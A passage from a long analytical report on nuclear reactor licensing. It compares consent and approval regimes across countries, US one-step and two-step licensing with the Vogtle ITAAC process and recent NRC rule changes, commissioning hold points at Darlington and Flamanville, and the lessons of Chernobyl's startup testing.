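| Britain: justification | Minister, with Parliament's approval | Before operation, in practice before construction | General case for a type of reactor | Yes, on important new evidence |
| Britain: development consent | Minister | Before main construction | Detailed site plans and environmental studies | Rarely, and the state may owe compensation |
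| Japan: local consent | Governor and mayor, by custom | For a restart, after the owner has paid for the plant | Regulator's completed review | They can object at any time but cannot legally stop the plant |

Switzerland introduced its general licence in the late 1970s, after protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst, near Basel. The government and parliament approved Kaiseraugst in the 1980s. Opposition around Basel continued, and at the end of the decade politicians abandoned the project despite these approvals. The federal government paid the project's owners 350 million francs in compensation. The Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 added an optional referendum, under which parliament's approval of a general licence goes to a national vote if 50,000 voters request one within 100 days.

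No project has yet reached such a vote. Three companies applied for general licences in 2008, and the government suspended the applications after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2017 voters approved an energy law that banned new general licences for power reactors. Petar Marjanović reported in June 2026 that parliament had lifted the ban (*Parliament Lifts Ban on New Nuclear Power Plants*). Voters can also challenge this change by referendum.

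In Sweden the government may permit a nuclear installation only if the host council agrees. The Environmental Code allows the government to override a refusal for a waste facility of exceptional national importance, but not for a reactor. Councils have used their position mostly on waste. In the 1990s SKB, the industry's waste company, studied two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, as possible repository sites. Residents of both voted against further work in local referendums, and SKB left, having paid for little more than desk studies. Östhammar, which already hosted the Forsmark reactors, approved the repository in 2020 by 38 council votes to 7. By then its councillors could read the regulator's favourable opinion and an environmental court's doubts about the copper canisters meant to hold the fuel.

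Britain examined the need for the Sizewell B reactor, its cost and its safety together, in a public inquiry that sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. Ministers have since separated these questions. Justification, which weighs benefits against harm to health, covers a whole class of reactor. In 2010 the energy secretary, who then made these decisions, justified two reactor designs, and the House of Commons approved both by more than ten to one. Each plant also needs development consent for its site. Planning examiners do not reconsider the national policy that new nuclear plants are needed, and they leave the reactor's safety to ONR. Councils near the site submit evidence but have no veto. The Scottish government has a veto in practice, because it controls the consents for large power stations in Scotland and opposes new nuclear plants.

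In Japan no statute makes a reactor's operation depend on local consent. Utilities sign safety agreements with the prefecture and the host town, and by custom they do not start a reactor until the governor and the mayor agree. The custom has stopped projects. In 1996 the town of Maki, in Niigata prefecture, held a referendum in which about 61 per cent opposed a planned plant. The result had no legal force, but the mayor sold town land inside the site to opponents of the plant, and the utility abandoned the project in 2003. Since the Fukushima accident, local leaders' decisions have mainly concerned restarts. The national regulator cleared two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, also in Niigata, in December 2017, and the governor agreed to a restart in November 2025. Earlier that year the prefectural assembly had rejected a petition for a referendum.

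### Whether the vote should come early

The strongest argument for voting early is that a late refusal costs more. When Finland refused in 1993, the utilities lost only an application. Swiss taxpayers paid 350 million francs when politicians abandoned Kaiseraugst after approving it, and in 1978 Austrian voters rejected a plant at Zwentendorf that was ready to run. Japan's local leaders have better safety evidence than any of these decision-makers, but the owner has already built the plant and loses money every month that they deliberate.

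Early votes are also supposed to give a project legitimacy. They give it legal authority, but political support can be narrow. Finland's parliament, which has 200 members, approved a nuclear plant in 2002 by 15 votes, nine years after rejecting a similar one by 17. Local consent can depend on whether a municipality already has a nuclear industry. Storuman and Malå had none and said no, while Eurajoki and Östhammar, which already had reactors and the jobs and tax income that came with them, said yes. Such hosts may understand the risks best, but they also have the most to lose by refusing, and a radioactive release would spread beyond the municipality.

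Critics of early votes object that they rest on little information. TVO's estimate of €3–4 billion for up to 1,800 megawatts looks very low beside Fennovoima's later figure of more than €7.5 billion for 1,200, even allowing for inflation and a different design. Finland addressed this by making the approval narrow and temporary. The five-year limit allowed the cabinet to end Olkiluoto 4 without having to show that anything was wrong with the project, and Fennovoima had to return to Parliament when it changed supplier because of how the 2010 decision described the plant. Under the new Act the decision will describe much less, so fewer changes will require a developer to return.

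A more serious worry is that political approval makes it hard for the regulator to refuse a licence. Finland offers only limited reassurance. The Rosatom plant that Parliament endorsed in 2014 still had no construction licence by 2022, but Fennovoima had not finished submitting its documents, so STUK never had to refuse a project that Parliament wanted. The other approvals didn't test this either, because TVO never applied for a construction licence for Olkiluoto 4, and Olkiluoto 3 got its licences.

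The ban on expensive commitments also ends with Parliament's vote, long before the regulator has finished its review. Fennovoima had spent about €600 million, roughly 8 per cent of the estimated cost, when its project collapsed, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. If STUK had found the design unacceptable in 2021, the company would already have cleared the site with Parliament's approval.

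## Building a reactor under one licence or two

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States must choose how much of the design to finish before it applies for permission to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, offers two routes. The company can get a construction permit for a preliminary design, then apply for an operating licence once the design is final. Or it can get a combined licence, which lets it build the plant and then run it if the finished plant passes the tests listed in the licence.

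### Where the two routes came from

The two-step route goes back to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which the Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1956. An applicant for a construction permit describes the site, the main design criteria and the safety questions that still need research. The NRC must be satisfied that the applicant can reasonably leave the missing details until later and will answer the open questions before it finishes building. The permit approves specific design features only if the applicant asks for that. Some years later the applicant submits the final design with its application for an operating licence, and the NRC can still demand changes or refuse.

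Opponents can also request a hearing at that point on anything in the final design. The NRC created the combined licence in 1989, in a new Part 52, after several utilities had spent years and billions of dollars on reactors that then stood finished or nearly finished without permission to run. Opponents sued because the new rules restricted hearings after construction. A panel of federal appeal judges partly agreed with them in 1990, but the full court upheld the rules in 1992. Congress wrote the combined licence into the Atomic Energy Act later that year.

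Part 52 also lets companies settle some questions before anyone has ordered a plant. The NRC can approve a location through an early site permit. It can certify a standard design, which later applicants may use without having to defend the design in their own hearings.

| | Construction permit, then operating licence | Combined licence |
|---|---|---|
| Design at the first decision | Preliminary | Close to complete |
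| Hearing that the law always requires | Before the construction permit | Before the combined licence |
| Hearings on request | On the permit, and again on the operating licence | On the licence, and again before fuel loading |
| Scope of the late hearing | Any issue in the final design | Whether the plant meets the criteria in the licence |
| NRC's last decision before operation | Whether to grant the operating licence | Whether the plant meets every criterion |
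| Changing the design while building | Fairly free, but the NRC judges the result at the end | Formal amendment for anything that the licence fixes |

### The list in a combined licence

The tests are called ITAAC, short for inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. Under section 185b of the Atomic Energy Act, meeting the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, in line with its licence and the law. The NRC quoted this standard in *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), its notice on the first reactor to complete the process.

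Vogtle is a power station in Georgia where Southern Nuclear, the licensee, added two AP1000 reactors, a standard Westinghouse design, to two older units. One item on its list deals with the flow of cooling water through the reactor. The design commitment is that the reactor coolant system will circulate enough water to remove heat from the core. To check this, the company runs all four coolant pumps at operating temperature and pressure, before any fuel is in the vessel, and measures the flow. It then calculates what the flow would be with fuel in place and a tenth of the steam generators' tubes plugged, as they might be after years of repairs. The acceptance criterion is a calculated flow of at least 301,670 US gallons a minute, or about 19 cubic metres a second.

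Both sides know the criteria for success years in advance, so the NRC cannot ask for 310,000 gallons after the pumps are installed. Many other items are less clear-cut, because their criterion is that a report exists and concludes that the component, as built, meets an engineering code. Most of the judgement is then made in preparing the report. For some standard designs, the NRC accepted criteria for systems that the vendor had not yet designed, such as digital controls, and the builder had to show later that it had followed an agreed design method.

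### How Vogtle closed its list

The NRC issued the Vogtle licences in February 2012 by four votes to one. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted the licences to require the company to apply the lessons of the Fukushima accident, which had happened eleven months earlier.

Whenever Southern Nuclear finished an item, it sent the NRC a closure notice. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* for unit 4 describes how staff reviewed these notices. They read every one and rejected any that merely asserted that the work was done. A notice had to quote the item word for word from the current licence and explain the method and the result. If an item required both an inspection and an analysis and the notice covered only one, the company had to submit a new notice. Staff also checked that the NRC had finished its planned inspections and that no relevant inspection finding was still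 open.

The NRC relied on inspectors, not on this reading, to establish whether the company had done the work properly. They independently checked a selected sample of the items and compared some of the notices with the records behind them. Inspectors based at the site also read the company's log of faults and repairs every day. Most of the technical evidence for any single item therefore came from the licensee, as with ONR's assessments.

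The basis for closing an item could change later, for example if workers replaced a valve or someone found an error in a calculation. If the change was material, the licensee had to send another notice and show that the plant still met the criterion. This happened with four items on unit 4. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC called for a warning within seven days of the discovery, or within 24 hours once the licensee had declared the whole list complete.

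The public's last chance to intervene comes shortly before fuel loading. The NRC must announce the intended operation at least 180 days before loading and allow 60 days for hearing requests. A petitioner must make an initial showing that the plant does not or will not meet a specific criterion, and that the failure would affect public safety. Anyone who thinks the criteria are too weak must petition the NRC separately to change the licence. The NRC may let the plant start while a hearing continues if it finds that the public would be adequately protected in the meantime.

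To give petitioners information they can use, the licensee must explain how it will complete every item still open 225 days before the planned loading date. At unit 4, NRC staff also reviewed these explanations at the licensee's request, and so found disagreements over what an item meant before the licensee did the work. Petitioners still have to argue from the licensee's own account, because few people outside the licensee and the NRC have measurements from inside an unfinished reactor.

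The commissioners delegated the final finding to their staff in 2013. Southern Nuclear completed the 398 items for unit 3 on 29 July 2022, according to Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner. Three days later, Veil (2022) told the commissioners in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* that her staff were ready to make the finding, and the staff made it on 3 August. Southern Nuclear notified the NRC on 20 July 2023 that it had completed all 364 items for unit 4, and the finding followed on 28 July.

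The NRC could decide within days because its staff had been checking items throughout construction. Bowman's *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met* (2022) is the letter telling the company that it could operate unit 3. Its routing slip shows that a project manager signed the draft in October 2020, when the company expected to finish much sooner than it did.

### What the list leaves out

Once the NRC has made its finding, the ITAAC stop being legal requirements. The licence's technical specifications, which are its operating limits, and its other conditions then apply. The company must comply with these before it loads fuel, but Veil pointed out that NRC staff do not verify this as part of the finding. The staff inspect the operating programmes separately. Georgia Power said in its announcement that it needed no further NRC finding to load fuel or begin the startup sequence.

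The "necessary and sufficient" test protects the builder from new demands at the end, but it also limits the regulator. If inspectors discover a serious weakness that no item on the list covers, the NRC cannot withhold its finding for that reason and has to use its general power to issue orders. It did so in March 2012, a month after Jaczko's dissent, when it ordered reactor owners, including Vogtle's, to prepare for the kind of prolonged power loss that had wrecked Fukushima. The builder's certainty therefore depends on the list being complete and on nothing important happening during construction.

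### The price of fixing a design early

The combined licence for Vogtle unit 4 originally had 869 items, 818 from the standard AP1000 design and 51 specific to the site. The NRC agreed to merge overlapping items and remove duplicates, which cut the list by more than half by the time the company finished. The NRC document does not list which items were merged or removed, so the smaller number alone cannot show whether the test became easier.

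The licence had also reached amendment 189, about one every three weeks since February 2012, although not all of them concerned the design. To change the certified part of the design, the company needed both an amendment and an exemption from the certification rule.

In 2012 NRC inspectors found that steel reinforcement already placed for the foundation of Vogtle unit 3 departed from the approved design. The company had to get a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete, which it did in March 2013. To reduce such stoppages, the NRC set up a procedure that let the company keep building at its own risk while it waited for some amendments. ONR makes a similar allowance for design changes in Britain. It is hard to tell how much the amendments contributed to Vogtle's long delay and high cost.

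### Why some developers have returned to two steps

Vogtle's builders started with a certified design and still had to change it repeatedly. Developers of new reactor types have less to start from. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer in Wyoming, and Kairos Power, which is developing the Hermes 2 test reactor in Tennessee, both chose the two-step route and have received construction permits. X-energy's Long Mott plant in Texas, which will use four gas-cooled reactors to make steam for a Dow chemical works, got its permit in November 2026. It was the NRC's third for an advanced reactor that year, according to Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*.

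A company with a construction permit can start building before its engineers finish the design, and can change details as suppliers and test results require. It also avoids paying for a complete design before it knows whether the NRC will accept the concept. A vendor with no finished plant has little to gain from committing to hundreds of acceptance criteria, many of which it would probably have to amend.

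In return, the developer accepts the risk that Part 52 was meant to remove. The Long Mott permit does not allow the company to load fuel or run the reactors, so the NRC will still review the final design when it has already spent most of the money. A developer can reduce this risk by asking the NRC to approve particular features early. The NRC took about 18 months over the Long Mott permit, and its staff finished their safety evaluation a month ahead of schedule. That is encouraging for construction permits but is little guide to operating licence reviews, because none of these developers had yet taken a commercial plant through one.

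### When construction starts

Under either route, the company needs the NRC's permission before it begins construction, so the definition of construction determines how much it can spend beforehand. NRC rules define construction to include foundations, piles and the assembly of structures that matter to safety. They exclude clearing and excavating the site, building roads and offices, and making components in a factory elsewhere. TerraPower broke ground on non-nuclear buildings at Kemmerer in June 2024, before the NRC had decided on its permit. A company can also ask for a separate authorisation to do limited foundation work before it receives the full permit.

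On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to relax this boundary. The plan would concentrate oversight on the systems that matter most to safety and allow some early site work under a general licence, which covers anyone who meets its terms, without an individual decision (NRC, 2026). The general licence would apply once the NRC had docketed the application, meaning that staff had found it complete enough to review but had not yet judged whether the plant is safe.

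The proposal would save time on work that carries no radiological risk. But the company would have spent more by the time the NRC decides, which would add to the pressure that Finland's ban on early commitments was written to prevent. Congress is considering a similar change for uranium enrichment plants. In November 2026 the House voted 394 to 3 for a bill that would let companies start building these plants at their own risk before they have a licence (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*).

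### The new rules and the proposals

Much of this law is changing quickly. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to speed up reviews, and in May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 required it to revise its regulations wholesale. By late November 2026, only some of the changes were final.

| Date | Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Rules of practice | Final, effective at once | Removes procedural rules that the NRC considered duplicative or contrary to statute |
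| 25 March 2026 | Part 53 | Final | Adds a licensing framework for any type of reactor |
| 15 April 2026 | Mandatory hearings | Final, effective 15 May | Removes the environmental findings that hearings had to make |
| 8 June 2026 | Policy on mandatory hearings | In force | Turns the hearing into an early public meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | Overhaul of reactor rules | Proposal | Allows earlier site work, longer renewal terms and more |
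| 11 September 2026 | Further reactor licensing and oversight changes | Proposal | Adds flexibility for existing plants and new applicants |
| 22 October 2026 | Data from federal demonstration reactors | Final | Lets applicants reuse Energy and Defense Department evidence |
| 3 November 2026 | Contested hearings | Final, for cases announced from 3 December | Sets deadlines and starts hearings sooner |
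| 11 November 2026 | Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act | Passed by the House only | Would drop the mandatory hearing if no affected party asks for one |
| 17 November 2026 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Direct final rule, effective 1 February 2027 unless serious objections arrive | Narrows the work of the NRC's independent expert committee |

Part 53 adds a framework but keeps the choice between one licence and two. Part 50 was written around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to seek exemptions from rules that made no sense for their designs. The NRC (2026) expects Part 53 to remove the need for most of these exemptions and to let companies complete their licensing in stages. A Part 53 combined licence still comes with a limited hearing before operation.

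In late October the July overhaul was still a proposal, and ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described the demonstration-data rule as the first major reactor change the NRC had completed under the executive order. Critics of that rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that military and Energy Department reactors would bring laxer standards. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements and that its staff will review each design independently.

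Hearings are the part of reactor licensing that has changed most. Congress made them compulsory in 1957, when the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1962 limited the requirement to construction permits. From 2010 the commissioners themselves held the hearings on combined licences, at the end of the review. *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that these hearings tested whether the staff had done their job and that the public took no part.

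Under the June policy, NRC staff will hold a public meeting near the site about 30 days after they accept an application. Each member of the public can speak for up to five minutes, within a comment period of up to three hours, and can send written comments for two weeks afterwards. The NRC argues that the old format used up time and money and that the law never prescribed a format. Its April rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), notes that an early hearing can no longer delay the licence.

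Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group in Pennsylvania, objected in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) that the meeting takes place before there is a safety review to examine and produces no findings. The group is right that the change removes an independent check. But the public could not speak at the old hearing, and people who live near a proposed plant may get more from questioning the staff early than from watching commissioners question them at the end. The policy still lets the commissioners review the staff's work, though they no longer have to do it in public.

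The November rule sorts contested hearings, in which an opponent challenges an application, into three tracks. New construction permits, new operating licences and combined licences without a pre-approved design normally go on the "standard" track. Combined licences for a certified design go on the shorter "focused" track. The NRC expects cases on both tracks to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest cases, such as small power increases, in less than six (National Law Review, 2026).

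Hearings will now begin soon after the NRC admits a challenge, without waiting for the staff's technical review. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, promised that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that holds up the rest (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). Each case will have a standard completion date, after which anyone raising a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. This will make it harder for opponents to bring in a problem that the staff's review finds after that date. The NRC dropped two proposals that would have made challenges even harder, by restricting representation by people who are not lawyers and by making opponents argue the merits before the NRC had decided whether to hear them.

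These changes also make the agency rely more on its staff's own review while it is losing people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

### Choosing between the routes

A combined licence suits a company that plans to build a reactor much like one already built. Its engineers can describe the plant in detail, lenders know which tests the reactor must pass before it can operate, and the November rule shortens the hearing. For the first plant of a new type, a construction permit makes more sense if the owner can afford to lose the investment should the operating licence review go badly. A utility that must recover its costs from customers is less able to take that risk than a developer with private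 backers or federal money.

The regulator's interests are more mixed. Under a combined licence, the NRC does its most difficult review before the plant is built, and has to write acceptance criteria it can rely on a decade later. The two-step route lets its staff do a second full review, using lessons from construction and from accidents elsewhere, but by then the plant is expensive to reject. The second review is worth having for an unfamiliar design, because nobody can yet write a complete list of what to verify in the finished plant.

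Under two licences, people living near a plant get a second broad opportunity to object once the final design is available. Under a combined licence, they need to find experts and money before construction starts, because afterwards they can contest little except whether the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. They do benefit from the NRC deciding before anyone has spent billions.

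Developers can use both routes in turn. TerraPower could take its first plant through two licences, certify the design as built, and offer later buyers a combined licence. Those buyers would gain little if TerraPower kept improving the design, because each change to the certified part would again need the NRC's approval.

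## Hold points from fuel loading to full power

Commissioning takes a finished reactor through tests up to full power. Under a US combined licence, the regulator makes its last required decision before fuel loading, when the plant still poses almost no hazard. Canada and France set further hold points between fuel loading and full power, and Britain's regulator can do the same.

### How the danger grows

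Before fuel arrives, a burst pipe can scald workers but cannot release radioactivity. Loading the fuel makes an accidental chain reaction possible. The fission products that make a reactor accident so serious start to build up only at first criticality, and their amount depends on the reactor's power and how long it has run.

The fuel in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off about 200 megawatts just after shutdown from a long run at that level. After a long run at 35 per cent power, the figure is about 70 megawatts, and at 1 per cent it is about 2. These figures would be lower during commissioning, because crews spend only days or weeks at each level. If the cooling pumps fail during the low-power tests, the crew has far longer to restore them than it would after months at full power.

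It is therefore safest to find each fault at the lowest power that will reveal it. In *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that operators use the tests to check each system against acceptance criteria, record baseline measurements for later comparison and try out the operating procedures. The table gives typical tests for a pressurised water reactor.

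| Stage | New danger | Typical tests | Faults they can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fuel | None from radiation | Pressurise the cooling circuit, run it hot, inject emergency cooling water, fill the containment building with compressed air | Leaks, vibrating pipes, weak pumps, wrongly wired valves |
| Fuel loading | Accidental chain reaction | Count neutrons as each fuel assembly goes in, then drop the control rods and time them | Misplaced fuel, sticking rods |
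| First criticality and very low power | Fission products begin to form | Measure how strongly each group of rods slows the reaction, and how the reaction responds to temperature | A core that behaves differently from the calculations |
| Partial power | Fuel needs cooling after shutdown | Compare the power instruments with the measured heat, trip the turbine on purpose, check radiation outside the shielding | Instruments that read low, slow valves, gaps in the shielding |
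| Full power | Largest stock of fission products | Run steadily for days or weeks, disconnect the plant from the grid | Overheating, wear, controls that overreact |

The earlier stages miss some faults. In early 2023, months after the NRC had found that Vogtle unit 3 met all its acceptance criteria, startup tests showed that a pipe in the cooling system was vibrating, and Southern Nuclear had to fix it before starting the reactor.

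Operators also leave out some tests on purpose. A vendor may run certain tests only on the first plant of a design, and later plants rely on the results. *LC21* (2026), ONR's guide to licence condition 21, tells inspectors to check that a licensee has justified relying on another plant's results.

### Who holds the gate

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets four hold points for a reactor returning from refurbishment, a rebuild of about three years in which crews replace the fuel channels and other worn parts. As CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments* explains, the operator needs permission before it:

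- loads fuel
- takes the reactor out of its "guaranteed shutdown state"
- exceeds 1 per cent of full power
- exceeds 35 per cent of full power.

In the guaranteed shutdown state the reactor cannot start, usually because the operator has dissolved a neutron absorber in the heavy water around the fuel. The reactor's licence requires the operator to obtain each release, and the commission has delegated the decisions to its chief regulatory operations officer. CNSC and the operator agree a protocol for each reactor that lists the documents due at each hold point.

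The largest rise in power, from 35 to 100 per cent, has no hold point. When CNSC removed the last hold point at Darlington unit 2 in Ontario in 2020, it told the owner, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), to confirm the remaining tests and show that the reactor could run steadily at full power. CNSC staff would monitor the work, according to OPG (2020). By 35 per cent the crew has seen the main systems work while the core produces heat, but the tests that load the equipment most heavily come later.

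France's nuclear regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), authorised the commissioning of Flamanville 3, a large new reactor in Normandy, on 7 May 2024 (ASN, 2024). The decision covered fuel loading, the startup tests and later operation, but the owner, EDF, still needed ASN's approval for certain steps. EDF began loading the 241 fuel assemblies within hours of the authorisation, according to World Nuclear News' *Authorisation issued for Flamanville EPR commissioning*. ASN approved first criticality on 2 September and still required EDF to seek its agreement at certain points in the rise to full power.

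EDF had hoped to reach full power by the end of 2024, according to AFP's *France's next-gen nuclear reactor gets green light* (2024), but did not do so until December 2025. It spent part of the extra year repairing leaking safety valves on the main cooling circuit. In its annual report for 2024, ASN judged that the reactor had started up in good safety conditions, but that the first months showed EDF needed to strengthen its control of operations. France had not commissioned a power reactor since 1999, so few of EDF's staff can have had recent experience of starting one.

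In Britain, some duties under condition 21 apply even if ONR sets no gate. The licensee must appoint qualified people to control, witness and assess the tests, and must keep full records of the results. It may not operate the plant, except to commission it, until it has considered a report on the completed stage and a safety case that takes account of every modification since construction began. ONR can add a final gate by notifying the licensee that it must submit this safety case and wait for consent before normal operation.

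In the United States, a company with a combined licence raises reactor power under its own test programme while NRC inspectors watch. Under the older two-licence route, the NRC often added a hold point in the 1980s by first issuing a licence limited to 5 per cent of full power.

In the United States, the company, which knows the plant best, is responsible for each step, and the NRC can still order a shutdown. In Canada, the operator has to stop and account for the last step before taking the next. Serious accidents during commissioning are too rare to show which system works better. The strongest argument for the extra hold points is that low-power tests produce the first measurements from an operating core, and a regulator that makes its last decision before fuel loading never has to consider them.

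### Darlington unit 4

Darlington unit 4 was the last of the station's four reactors to be refurbished. Ramzi Jammal, CNSC's chief regulatory operations officer, released each hold point by letter. The first was *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (Jammal, 2025), and the letters for hold points 2, 3 and 4 followed in 2026.

| Step permitted | OPG's request | Release | Days waited | Days until the next request |
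|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load fuel | 22 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 6 | 142 |
| Leave guaranteed shutdown | 17 January 2026 | 19 January 2026 | 2 | 24 |
| Exceed 1 per cent power | 12 February 2026 | 16 February 2026 | 4 | 16 |
| Exceed 35 per cent power | 4 March 2026 | 7 March 2026 | 3 | – |

OPG waited 15 days in total, about 8 per cent of the 197 days between its first request and the last release, which came on a Saturday. At unit 3, OPG had waited four days for permission to load fuel in November 2022.

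CNSC could decide this quickly because its staff had done most of the checking beforehand. According to CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart*, staff follow a monitoring plan that matches the operator's schedule, and their inspections and technical reviews inform the recommendation on each release. For each hold point, OPG submitted a "completion assurance document" to show that it had met the conditions. CNSC staff then wrote an assessment, and all four assessments have the same date as Jammal's letter. He therefore had the final version for a few hours at most, so the quality of each decision depended on the staff's earlier work.

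Jammal reported no failed tests in the letters, but he did record a problem with unfinished work. At the third hold point he attached a special condition because OPG had deferred a "large number of items", many of them until after the fourth and final hold point. OPG had emailed one bulk deferral on the day of its request and two more over the following weekend. The deferrals included open items on the emergency cooling system and on the main circuit that cools the fuel.

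Jammal accepted his staff's view that the deferrals were tolerable, and wrote that they did not appreciably increase the risk. He asked OPG to report the completion of each item before its new deadline, and to give firm dates for anything left until after the refurbishment. He did not describe the individual items, which could have been anything from missing signatures to missing tests. His condition let CNSC track the work, but after the fourth hold point was released, CNSC could no longer withhold a release until the work was finished, and would have had to use its general enforcement powers against a running plant.

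OPG also had a public date to meet. On 2 February 2026 the Ontario government announced that the reactor would return to service four months early and that the whole refurbishment would come in $150 million under budget. Paul Calandra's *Ontario Delivers Darlington Refurbishment Project Ahead of Schedule and Under Budget* (2026), a copy of the announcement on an Ontario politician's website, gives 12 February as the expected start of power testing. OPG asked to exceed 1 per cent power on that day, with work still open. Holding the reactor for another month would have contradicted a minister's announcement, though this doesn't show that CNSC gave way to the schedule. OPG (2026) told investors that by 12 March the reactor was supplying the grid and had run at high power.

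### Chernobyl unit 4

Chernobyl unit 4 went into service in December 1983 with a safety feature that nobody had tested on that unit. If the plant lost outside power during a major pipe break, the still-spinning turbine was meant to power cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg reported in 1991 that this feature should have been tested in the trials before operation. Its report is an annex to the IAEA safety advisory group's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

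Engineers already knew the feature might not work. In a test at unit 3 in 1982, the slowing generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. They modified the equipment and tried again in 1984 and 1985. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the 1986 test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the earlier results had been unsatisfactory. The reactor exploded during the next attempt, on 26 April 1986.

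Delaying the test had made it more dangerous. In a fresh core of this reactor type, the RBMK, the chain reaction slowed when cooling water turned to steam. As the fuel aged and operators removed the extra absorbers installed with it, the effect reversed, and steam sped up the reaction. By 1986, Unit 4's core had reached this condition and held a large stock of fission products. The same test on the new core in 1983 would probably not have destroyed the reactor.

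In late 1983, startup tests at Chernobyl unit 4 and the Ignalina plant in Lithuania did reveal a more serious fault. The control rods could briefly speed up the reaction when they entered the core from their highest position. A graphite section hung below the absorbing part of each rod. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water.

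The specialists in charge of the startup proposed limiting how far operators could withdraw the rods and changing the rods' design. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the fault and recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods. Shteynberg's commission found that nobody had carried out any of these measures before the accident. The IAEA group thought people had widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Those conditions arose in 1986, when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button with nearly all the rods withdrawn. The group was not certain what started the power surge, but considered the rods' effect probably decisive.

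A regulator could have refused to accept the plant until the designers had dealt with the rods. But until 1984, the Soviet committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The IAEA group concluded that the regulatory system could not withstand pressure for production. Shteynberg's commission did not explain why unit 4 entered service without the turbine test, so schedule pressure is a plausible but unestablished reason.

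Requiring only the turbine test before acceptance would have left the reactor's main weaknesses in place. The IAEA group listed other events, such as a pump failure or a burst fuel channel, that could have set off much the same accident. Withholding acceptance until the control rods were safe would have removed more of the danger.

Britain's licence condition 21 would stop a plant from entering normal operation with a required test outstanding. But the licensee writes the arrangements that determine which tests are required, so the protection depends on someone noticing if a test has been left out. At Darlington, CNSC knew that work was outstanding and set conditions for finishing it, which was considerably better than what happened at Chernobyl.

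### Changing the terms of a test

The 1986 test also shows what happens when staff change the conditions of a test as they go. The crew planned to run it at 700 megawatts of heat. The afternoon before, the grid controller in Kiev asked for a postponement, and the reactor ran at half power for hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. That night the power fell almost to zero. The crew could raise it only to 200 megawatts but ran the test anyway.

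The IAEA group called the unapproved changes the most reprehensible of the operators' actions. It argued that when a procedure turns out not to work, staff should stop the test while they evaluate any change through a process planned in advance. Soviet rules did not require the plant to get the regulator's approval for this test. The commission thought the plant had wrongly treated the test as purely electrical, although it affected the reactor's cooling and protection systems. It also thought the designers and the regulator should both have approved the test.

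Acceptance criteria can slip in the same way. A core measurement rarely matches the prediction exactly, so if engineers can choose the permitted difference after seeing the result, almost any reactor will pass. US combined licences avoid this by fixing the criteria years in advance, but only for tests done before fuel loading.

Fixed criteria sometimes hold up a sound reactor because the prediction was wrong. To deal with this, ONR lets qualified people change commissioning instructions after a systematic review, with independent safety oversight where appropriate. This works only if the reviewers can tolerate a delay, which is hardest near the end of a project, when each day at less than full power costs the owner money.

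Hinkley Point C has not reached that stage. In September 2025 ONR found that NNB GenCo was making good progress drafting the operating rules and instructions it will need before testing with radioactive material. In May 2026 ONR inspected the arrangements for who will make decisions during commissioning. It rated them green, but wanted simpler processes and clearer routes for referring problems upwards as the number of tests grows.

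## Permission to restart a reactor

A shut-down reactor is usually less dangerous than one at full power, but it earns no revenue. The rules for restarting it depend on why it stopped. British reactors need the regulator's consent to restart after a planned outage, while American reactors normally do not. After a serious finding, regulators in both countries can keep a plant shut until the owner has addressed their concerns. An owner who wants to restart a plant after years of shutdown, or after declaring it permanently closed, may have to qualify again under new rules.

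| Case | What the owner had to show | Time shut | Who had to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| British reactor, planned outage | The plant is safe to start and to run until its next shutdown | Usually weeks | Owner |
| US reactor, planned outage | Nothing in advance, though the plant must meet its operating limits | Usually weeks | Regulator, if it wants to stop the restart |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | It had repaired the damage and corrected the failures behind it | Two years | Owner |
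| Hunterston B reactor 3, Scotland | The cracked core would still shut down and stay cool | Nearly two and a half years | Owner |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | The plant met the standards written after Fukushima | Nearly 14 years | Owner |
| Tsuruga 2, Japan | No active fault ran beneath the reactor | Shut since 2011, rejected in 2024 | Owner |
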